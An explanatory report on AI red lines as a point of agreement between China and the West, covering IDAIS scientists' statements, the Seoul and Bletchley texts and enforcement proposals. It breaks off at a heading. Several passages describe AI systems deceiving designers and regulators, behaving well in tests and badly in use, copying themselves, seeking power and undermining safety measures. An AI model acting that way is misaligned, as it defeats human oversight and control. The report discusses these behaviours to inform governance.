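# AI red lines as a point of agreement between China and the West

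## What is an AI red line, and why might China and the West agree on one?

An AI red line is a limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do, or on what people may use it for, that should hold regardless of the benefits of crossing it. The idea comes from arms control and the laws of war. Chinese and Western scientists have published joint lists of AI red lines since 2024, and a campaign at the United Nations has asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. China and the United States matter most to any such agreement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) attributes most global progress in AI to the two countries. They are also rivals. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and both countries see leadership in AI as critical to national security.

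Definitions of an AI red line differ slightly. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the campaign at the United Nations, defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Yi Zeng, a Beijing researcher who signed that call, takes a more suspicious approach with Guan and colleagues in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They presume distrust in advanced AI and want red lines to serve as an outer fail-safe that holds even if a system's built-in ethics have failed. Their red lines would bind the people who build and run AI as well as the systems.

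A use red line restricts what people and states do with AI, for example by barring governments from handing a nuclear launch decision to an AI system. A behaviour red line restricts what an AI system itself does or can do, such as copying itself without human approval. One subject can need both, as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and other members of an expert council showed with surveillance in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The European Union's AI Act limits how people may use AI video surveillance, which is a use red line. A rule that an AI agent must never spy through webcams, even to help with a user's legitimate request, is a behaviour red line. Governments would typically enforce the use red line by punishing offenders afterwards. For the behaviour red line, Russell and the other council members also consider design requirements that developers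 must meet in advance.

A red line on AI behaviour can prohibit what a system does or what it could do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a list that includes both kinds. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out systems that are able to copy themselves without approval, so a model that could do this but never has would already be over the line. The statement's line on power-seeking rules out only actions.

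Legislators have mostly preferred to restrict uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds more prohibitions on uses than on capabilities in the jurisdictions it covers, and about half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law. The international debate is largely about prohibitions on capabilities, which would require a developer to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability before it reaches the market. So a country can have many AI prohibitions and still have accepted none of the red lines that the scientists care about most.

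Most proposed behaviour red lines concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report that Zeng led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, uses the term more broadly to include leading specialised models and the agents and robots that developers build on frontier models.

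Nearly every proposal mentions two dangers, loss of control and uplift. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives someone attempting a harmful task. Red lines on weapons are usually about uplift, because the worry is that AI will help someone build a weapon they could not have built alone.

### Prohibitions and thresholds

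The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable as a category. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with managed mitigation, in which someone accepts a risk after reducing it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies left room for mitigation when they pledged to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

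Suppose a developer finds that its new model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. If the rule forbids models with that ability, the developer cannot release it. Under an intolerable-risk threshold, the developer can add filters, screen users, guard the model against theft, conclude that the remaining risk is tolerable, and release it. Whether the model is released then depends largely on how "adequately" is interpreted and by whom.

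Campaigners do not always distinguish between the two. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* counts companies' frontier safety frameworks as red lines already in operation. These frameworks are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The example given is a rule in OpenAI's framework that further development of models above a critical level of skill at cyberattack must halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards. Because development can then resume, the rule fits poorly with a ban "under any circumstances".

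A red line may still contain a condition, as in "No copying without human approval." Two governments that distrust each other will find it much harder to agree on whether a safeguard is adequate, which is a question of judgement, than on whether somebody gave approval, which is a question of fact.

### The argument for red lines between rivals

The basic argument is that some AI disasters would harm both sides. A pathogen engineered in one country can infect people in the other, and an AI system that nobody can shut down may not stay in the country that built it. So each government has a reason to want the other's developers to hold back, but neither wants to hold back alone, because the other might take the lead. If both accept the same prohibition, each gives up something it wouldn't want anyone to do and gets the other's restraint in return. Broader AI rules would raise issues on which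 the two political systems disagree, such as what people may publish. The campaigners at the United Nations therefore describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree.

Cold War history gives the argument some support. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology, the first being risks that no single country can manage. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States benefited from safer Soviet weapons, and the devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The one comparable case for AI so far came in November 2024, when the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the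 decision to use nuclear weapons.

There is also evidence that the two countries worry about similar things. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the United States and China and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy, where the overlap was weak. However, they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since rescinded. Shared concerns also don't mean that the two countries agree on what to forbid.

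The argument works only if both governments believe in the catastrophe and neither expects to gain too much by crossing the line first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) states both conditions. It says that states' incentives may depend sensitively on the gap in capability between the leading country and the next, and that states that believe strongly in large-scale AI risk would also worry less about sovereignty and verification. It then assumes that countries that sign an agreement would see AI as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because leading figures in AI from both countries have signed a statement to that effect. But they signed as individuals, and whether their governments share their view is in dispute.

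The shared-loss argument does not apply to every proposed red line. It fits loss of control and engineered pathogens well, but it fits a ban on mass surveillance badly, because surveillance mainly harms a government's own citizens and does little harm to a rival. The organisers of the Global Call include mass surveillance among their examples, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that it is absent from the six areas in which they report agreement across their workshops.

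### The doubt about vague lists

Rivals can sign a vague list and mean different things by it. The scientists' list of 2024 would forbid AI systems to "unduly" increase their own power, or to "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, but it sets no threshold for either term. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest article on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains why power-seeking is hard to define. A persuasive answer might count, and so might an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task that a user has set. Self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. The article suggests describing one clearly acceptable case and one clearly unacceptable case, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

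Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Track 2 dialogues are talks between experts who do not speak for their governments but may inform them. The Chinese and American participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, and each team wrote its own glossary.

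The American and Chinese glossary entries on loss of control overlap but differ in scope. The American entry, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines it as a context in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. Li Qiang, who wrote the entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and had to propose one. Li's definition includes the failure of human oversight, but also any system that fails to operate as humans intended, which read literally would include ordinary malfunctions. It also covers losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, so that terrorists could obtain it through AI. The American definition doesn't include this danger, which a Western reader would probably classify as uplift. Two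 delegations could therefore sign a ban on "loss of control" and disagree about what it covers, though both would include a system that nobody can supervise.

Western definitions of catastrophic risk also differ from one another. The American experts in the Brookings dialogue define it as a risk of permanently harming at least 20% of a nation's population, or of making at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. California's law on frontier AI, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The World Internet Conference definition has no numerical threshold.

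Greater precision would help, but AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identified a specification problem: the more exactly someone defines a threshold, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the danger that prompted it. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines work. One, formerly at a leading AI company, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". For two governments with little trust in each other, a crude rule that both interpret the same way may work better than a subtle one, even if it catches some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones.

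### Five levels of commitment

Texts on red lines fall roughly into five levels, depending on how firmly they commit their signatories.

1. A statement by individuals. Scientists or public figures sign in their own names, and no government owes anything as a result. The IDAIS statements belong here, and so does the Global Call, although organisations have signed it as well.
2. A company pledge. A developer makes a public promise, as in Seoul, which it can later rewrite or drop.
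3. A domestic rule. One government binds the people and companies under its own jurisdiction. The prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act are an example.
4. A joint government statement. Two or more governments declare the same limit, usually with no penalty for breaking it and no inspection. The American and Chinese presidents' agreement on nuclear weapons is of this sort.
5. A treaty with verification. Governments take on legal duties and accept some means by which each can check that the others are keeping them.

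A domestic rule often has more legal force than a joint statement because it can carry fines. This report still ranks joint statements higher because two governments must agree to make one, whereas a parliament can change a domestic rule without consulting another country.

No agreement on AI red lines has reached the fifth level. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is binding, but it deals with human rights and provides for no international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 shows what verification adds. It created an inspectorate that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectorate. For AI, verified agreements exist only as drafts. Under the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*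 (2025), states would promise not to develop AI far beyond human ability by any means, and would accept verification of that promise.

### Main texts, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: At the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford, Chinese and Western scientists call for coordinated global action on AI risks.
- November 2023: China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks.
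- March 2024: IDAIS scientists meeting in Beijing propose five red lines.
- May 2024: In Seoul, 16 AI developers pledge to set intolerable-risk thresholds, and 27 countries and the European Union, without China, sign a ministerial statement.
- June 2024: The European Union enacts its AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI.
- September 2024: In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice, scientists ask developers to prove to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines.
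- November 2024: Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 2025: IDAIS scientists hold their fourth meeting, in Shanghai.
- 22 September 2025: The Global Call for AI Red Lines opens at the United Nations.
- April 2026: IDAIS scientists in London warn that frontier AI is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.
- May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records.
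- July 2026: The United Nations' scientific panel on AI publishes its preliminary report, and governments hold their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- July 2026: In Shanghai, 29 countries sign the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.

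## What did Chinese and Western scientists agree on?

Chinese and Western scientists have signed five joint statements since 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The March 2024 statement from Beijing lists five red lines. Its signatories described the list as incomplete and promised to build on it, but later meetings concentrated on enforcement, specifically who must prove that a system is safe, to whom, and at what stage of development. By April 2026 the scientists' proposals looked more like rules for testing and delaying new models than like prohibitions.

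### Who met and who signed

Four computer scientists founded the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have each won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford and published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the series, has worked with different partners at each meeting since.

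The table below follows the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* is the source for the co-host in Beijing, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) is the source for the London names.

| Meeting | Hosts | Signatories working in China | Signatories from elsewhere |
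|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | The four founders | 4 of 19, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Max Tegmark of MIT, Karine Perset of the OECD |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 13 of 24, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI | Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Toby Ord of Oxford |
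| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 11 of 31, including Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland, Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 of 32, including Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the AI company StepFun | Geoffrey Hinton, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety |
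| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, among others | Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others |

The series' website lists hosts but no donors. In 2024 IT-Online described the Safe AI Forum as a project of FAR AI, a research nonprofit, and Silicon UK reported that a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, supports the series. That nonprofit is presumably FAR AI.

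People from Chinese AI companies signed before people from leading Western ones did. In Beijing the signatories included the head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, while nearly all the Western signatories worked at universities or nonprofits. The first employee of a leading Western developer to sign was Bowman, in Venice. In Shanghai the signatories included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted that meeting, and its director, Zhou Bowen, attended. He is not listed as a signatory, but two of the laboratory's researchers are.

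### The five Beijing red lines

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** Under the IDAIS list, no AI system may "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes making new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that could train its own successor unaided would cross the line, but one that could only make weaker models would not. In the Ditchley Park statement, the scientists wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies, which becomes very difficult if the system can keep making more.

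The signatories did not define "approval", so it is unclear whether an engineer who gives an AI agent blanket permission to retrain itself has approved each later improvement. Under a strict reading of "approval and assistance", people must help with an improvement as well as approve it, so a developer that approved fully automated AI research would still breach the line.

**Power seeking.** No AI system may "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The organisers' summary describes this as a ban on developing systems that can seek power, which would be much broader. The word "unduly" allows some gains, such as those of a trading system built to make money, but the signatories did not define the limit.

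The red line on power-seeking also covers only the AI system's own power. A government or company could use an obedient system to entrench itself without crossing that line. At Ditchley Park, the scientists had warned that even aligned AI systems, which do what their designers intend, could disempower existing institutions, but none of the five red lines covers that danger.

**Assisting weapon development.** This red line forbids AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to produce designs for weapons of mass destruction. It also forbids AI systems to breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties bind states, so the scientists presumably meant that AI must not help anyone violate them.

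The list gives no baseline for "substantially." The same model might add a great deal to what a student can do with a library but almost nothing to what a weapons laboratory already knows. "Actors" is just as vague. Taken literally, the line would stop American and Chinese government laboratories from using AI to improve their nuclear warhead designs. Neither government seems likely to accept that, and the scientists may not have intended it. In London two years later, they wrote about "non-state actors" and used a clearer baseline, reporting that AI gave substantial uplift in writing virology protocols compared with access to the internet alone.

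**Cyberattacks.** The scientists also ruled out any system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" and thereby cause serious financial losses or comparable damage. This red line does not cover a tool that a human hacker directs step by step, but the signatories did not specify how much direction is enough to exempt a system. They also did not say how large a loss counts as "serious", and the size of a loss depends partly on the victim. The same model might be able to cripple a hospital that runs old software but fail against a well-defended bank.

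Another difficulty is that defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, because a model that can find a flaw can help someone fix it. In London, the scientists recommended giving verified defenders early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, which implies that such models will exist. The Beijing red line, however, would rule out models with the most dangerous of those capabilities.

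**Deception.** The last red line protects the other four by ruling out any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross them. It doesn't cover lying to ordinary users or misleading designers about anything else. The wording doesn't require intent, so a model that reliably behaved well in tests and badly in use would cross the line. But "consistently" allows occasional deception, and a single successful deception about an ability such as self-copying could cause serious harm.

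Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. The scientists agreed more on the dangers than on the exact limits. The signatories recognised this gap and called for ways to put the red lines into practice before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them.

### The Beijing enforcement plan

The IDAIS scientists wanted each country to immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A training run is the process of building a model from data, so a government that registered the run would know about a powerful model before it was finished. The scientists also wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.

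In IDAIS (2023), the scientists recommended registering models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. The later Beijing plan extended registration to training runs and added a threshold for computing power, but it did not mention open-source models specifically. That omission matters because anyone can copy and modify an open model once its developer releases it.

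The second part of the plan gave countries an incentive for strong rules. Regulators in each country would adopt similar rules against crossing the red lines. An international audit would then check whether a country's rules met the global standard, and only countries that passed would have access to global markets. A developer in a country with weak rules would lose foreign customers, so both the developer and its government would have a reason to want stronger rules.

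The scientists did not say who would conduct the audit or who would close the markets. The plan would probably work best on smaller countries that depend on selling abroad. It would be harder to use against the United States or China, which have large domestic markets and would have to help enforce it. It would put little pressure on developers of systems that were never meant to be sold, such as military systems or models for internal research. The audit would examine a country's regulations, so a country could pass with good rules that it enforced badly.

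Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems would not cross the red lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A test can show that a model failed to copy itself on a particular occasion, but a proof would have to rule out the possibility under stated assumptions. The signatories accepted either kind of evidence and didn't specify who had to be convinced. At Ditchley Park, they had said earlier that developers would have to satisfy regulators before releasing their systems and, for the most advanced ones, during training as well.

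The scientists also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They had made a similar request in 2023, specifying that the government share should go to academic and nonprofit research on safety and governance. At the later Venice meeting, they no longer asked for a fixed share, but for international research funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

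In 2023 the scientists proposed that crossing a red line should trigger the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies, but they did not name any red lines. Their 2024 Beijing plan named five, but it included no automatic shutdown or other penalty for a system that had already crossed one.

### How Venice turned the list into duties

The Venice meeting focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines, as IT-Online reported. The resulting IDAIS statement contains three proposals.

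The first is for emergency preparedness agreements and institutions. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks within its borders. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response. The body could later set standards for verifying that states enforce their own safety rules, and access to markets is again a possible incentive.

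The scientists also proposed a safety assurance framework, which of their proposals comes closest to turning the Beijing list into law. Developers would have to show their domestic authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as the five from Beijing. Regulators would decide which models need close attention by using early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be near or over a red line.

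Suppose regulators set an early-warning threshold for biological weapons at the point where a model can solve virology laboratory problems as well as a trained specialist. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims. The state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

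Developers would have a duty to keep monitoring their models after release, and could use automatic checks that shut a model down if someone ran it in conditions that the safety case didn't cover. The scientists also suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public interest, like that of doctors and lawyers.

Zhou Bowen had already proposed a two-stage system of this kind, with yellow warning lines and red lines for AI, at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai (Concordia AI, *Special Edition*, 2025). Two researchers from his laboratory signed the Venice statement.

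The framework does not specify whether a developer's safety case could rely on filters and user checks. These safeguards would not satisfy the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which forbids AI systems from having the ability to carry them out. The Venice scientists still referred to red lines, but they also wanted to build on companies' voluntary safety policies, which often accept such safeguards.

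The third proposal was for independent research on safety and verification, to help states check developers' claims and eventually one another's. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it through international funds. The scientists wanted methods that protect private information, since neither companies nor rival states are likely to open all their systems to inspectors. They suggested independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also asked states to keep cooperation on AI safety separate from the competition to build more capable AI.

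### Deception in Shanghai, misuse in London

The Shanghai statement of July 2025 focused on AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. According to IDAIS, the scientists cited current systems that "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety measures. The Beijing signatories had wanted reliable tests for red lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them, but by the Shanghai scientists' account, at least some of that risk already existed.

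The scientists recommended three actions. Governments should require safety assurance from developers, including rigorous evaluations, attempts by testers to make models misbehave, and monitoring before and after release. The international community should establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, rather than relying on safety features added later.

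The organisers describe the new red lines as actions that AI must never take, and Concordia AI calls them behavioural. Most of the Beijing list instead concerned what AI systems were able to do. If red lines covered only actions, regulators might learn of a violation only after it had happened, but developers would not have to prove that a capable model lacked a hidden ability.

Chinese coverage also reflected a change in focus between the Beijing and Shanghai statements. *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (古, 2025) described the Beijing statement as an effort to restrain the development and use of AI and prevent its abuse. It compared this restraint to the magic headband that controls the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*. It described the Shanghai statement as being about alignment, control and avoiding risks in advance.

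The London statement of April 2026 addressed misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in English and Chinese. The scientists predicted that non-state actors with few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly, although AI already outperformed PhD-level experts on some tasks relevant to designing pathogens. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate prevention.

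In the London statement, which does not use the phrase "red line", the scientists proposed capability thresholds for cyberattack that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a legal compact to establish these thresholds because they considered voluntary commitments insufficient. The delays, which would not necessarily be permanent, would give developers and defenders time to assess the risks and fix vulnerabilities. This is especially important for models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) anyone can download, because nobody can recall such a model after its release.

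For biology, they recommended restricting dangerous capabilities and data to verified users until better defences are available. They also proposed levels of oversight similar to those for biological laboratories, with authorities getting early access to high-risk models so that developers would not make the most important judgements alone. This position is less absolute than the one in Beijing, because they accepted that some dangerous capabilities will exist and sought to control who can use them and when.

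The scientists' warnings became more urgent over the same period. In 2023 they thought AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". In Venice they warned that catastrophic risks could arrive at any time. In Shanghai they cited the behaviour of existing systems, and in London they expected significant damage from cyberattacks within a year. As they came to expect harm sooner, they made more specific proposals for testing and defence, and focused less on finding capabilities that nobody should ever develop.

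### What officials heard

On the second day of the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement and that the discussion focused on the need for international cooperation. Their account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, does not name the officials or mention any commitment to adopt the list. The proposal reached people in government, but a favourable reaction in private is weak evidence that the government accepted the red lines.

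The scientists met senior officials and technology executives again after the Shanghai dialogue. Hinton also met separately with Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, and with Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Both spoke about the importance of safety alongside development. However, Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, found that the official summaries of these meetings did not specify which AI risks the participants had discussed.

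In Venice the scientists presented their proposals to a group of policymakers. The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues do not mention a similar session with senior American officials.

### Broader scientific agreement

Larger groups of scientists have agreed on less. In April 2025, two months after the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris, more than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore. They included Xue Lan of Tsinghua (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which sets out research problems in making general-purpose AI safe.

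Some of the research problems the experts listed are directly relevant to red lines, including how to measure dangerous capabilities, a system's tendency to use them, and the risk of losing control. A regulator would need such measurements to apply the Beijing list. But agreeing that scientists should learn to measure a danger is much easier than agreeing on how much of it to allow. The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025) also presents the document as a set of shared technical priorities, with an emphasis on oversight.

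*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They gave more attention to autonomous AI agents and to society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, Fudan University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the companies Huawei and Ant Group. Neither company has an employee on the signatory lists from the first four IDAIS meetings. A company may find it easier to support a research agenda than a list of prohibitions that could apply to its own products.

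Bengio also led DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which the British government commissioned. More than 100 independent experts from over 30 countries assessed AI's capabilities, its risks and the available ways to manage those risks. They treated policy recommendations as outside the report's scope, so they did not propose red lines, but policymakers can use their evidence to decide where to set limits.

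## What did companies and governments promise in Seoul?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set risk thresholds for their own models, and governments promised to work on shared ones. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the governments' statement, but China did not. Twelve companies, none of them Chinese, have since published safety frameworks. Governments appear never to have agreed on a shared threshold.

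### The Bletchley Declaration

China and the United States had both signed an earlier text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Its signatories saw the main dangers of frontier AI as intentional misuse and loss of human control caused by behaviour that people did not intend. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

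The governments that signed the declaration agreed to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ according to national circumstances and law. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. However, they did not name any ability that a model must not have, any use that states would give up, or any level of risk that would be too high. A government could sign the declaration without changing any of its domestic rules. The declaration is good evidence that Beijing and Washington recognised the same dangers in 2023, but not that they agreed on limits.

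Four leading developers made a more specific promise at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The company pledge

Nine of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul were American. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese one, and the rest came from Canada, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text they signed, which has eight numbered promises. The first four describe how a company should decide whether a model is too dangerous.

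1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, gives examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close its models are to the thresholds.
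3. It explains how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting it from theft.
4. It sets out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

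The other four promises concern investment in safety, internal responsibility, public transparency and the role of outsiders.

The last part of the fourth promise comes closest to a red line, because it commits a company to stop. But each company decides when that applies, since it chooses the threshold, tests the model, selects the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. The signatories may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Two companies could therefore build models with the same hacking ability and make opposite decisions without breaking the pledge. One might have to act because its threshold is the ability itself, while the other might carry on because its threshold is a level of expected damage that its model, with safeguards, doesn't reach.

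A company can also change its threshold. The signatories said their approaches might evolve with the science, provided they explained the changes publicly. A developer whose new model was about to reach a threshold could raise that threshold, publish its reasons and still comply with the text.

Under the pledge, companies should take input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". In practice, Zhipu would consult Beijing and OpenAI would consult Washington, which gives the two companies no particular reason to arrive at the same threshold. Companies may also keep commercially sensitive details from the public while sharing them with their home governments. Chinese officials would therefore learn less about American models than American officials would, and vice versa, so the pledge does little to help either government check on the other's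 developers.

The companies agreed that their thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined. If China and the United States signed a treaty containing an AI red line, the signatory companies from both countries would already have promised to align their thresholds with it.

At the time, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, welcomed the company thresholds but treated international red lines as still to be agreed. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, she called it "vital" to get international agreement on where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous.

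### The ministerial statement

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were more specific than the Bletchley signatories about what could make a model dangerous. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of severe risk. A model could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without explicit human approval.

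These risks overlap heavily with the red lines that the IDAIS scientists had proposed in Beijing ten weeks earlier. The ministers referred to non-state actors, which avoided the Beijing list's difficulty with governments' own weapons laboratories. But they did not include cyberattacks among the severe risks. They also did not prohibit anything, and recognised only that the capabilities they described "could" pose severe risks.

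The ministers promised to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a risk would be severe without appropriate mitigation. This is a lower bar than the companies' threshold for intolerable risk. A threshold for severe risk shows when safeguards become necessary, whereas one for intolerable risk is supposed to show when safeguards have failed and development must stop. The ministers also said only that they had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly reported in its headline that 27 nations and the EU were to set red lines on AI risk, which overstated what the ministers had promised.

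The statement also covered only some frontier models. The ministers recognised a role for governments in managing the risks of models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes military systems and models that a company uses only internally. In this report's ranking of commitments, the text has the form of a joint government statement but is not a red line, because it sets no shared limit.

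The ministers heard a stronger proposal from Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse, who spoke for Concordia AI and not for the Chinese government, asked them to build an international consensus on red lines and cited the scientists' Beijing list. He also wanted a testing network that covered every major centre of frontier AI development and could detect when a model was approaching a red line. He proposed shared procedures for responding, which might require developers to do more safety research under closer human oversight until they had proved a system safe.

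### Why China did not sign

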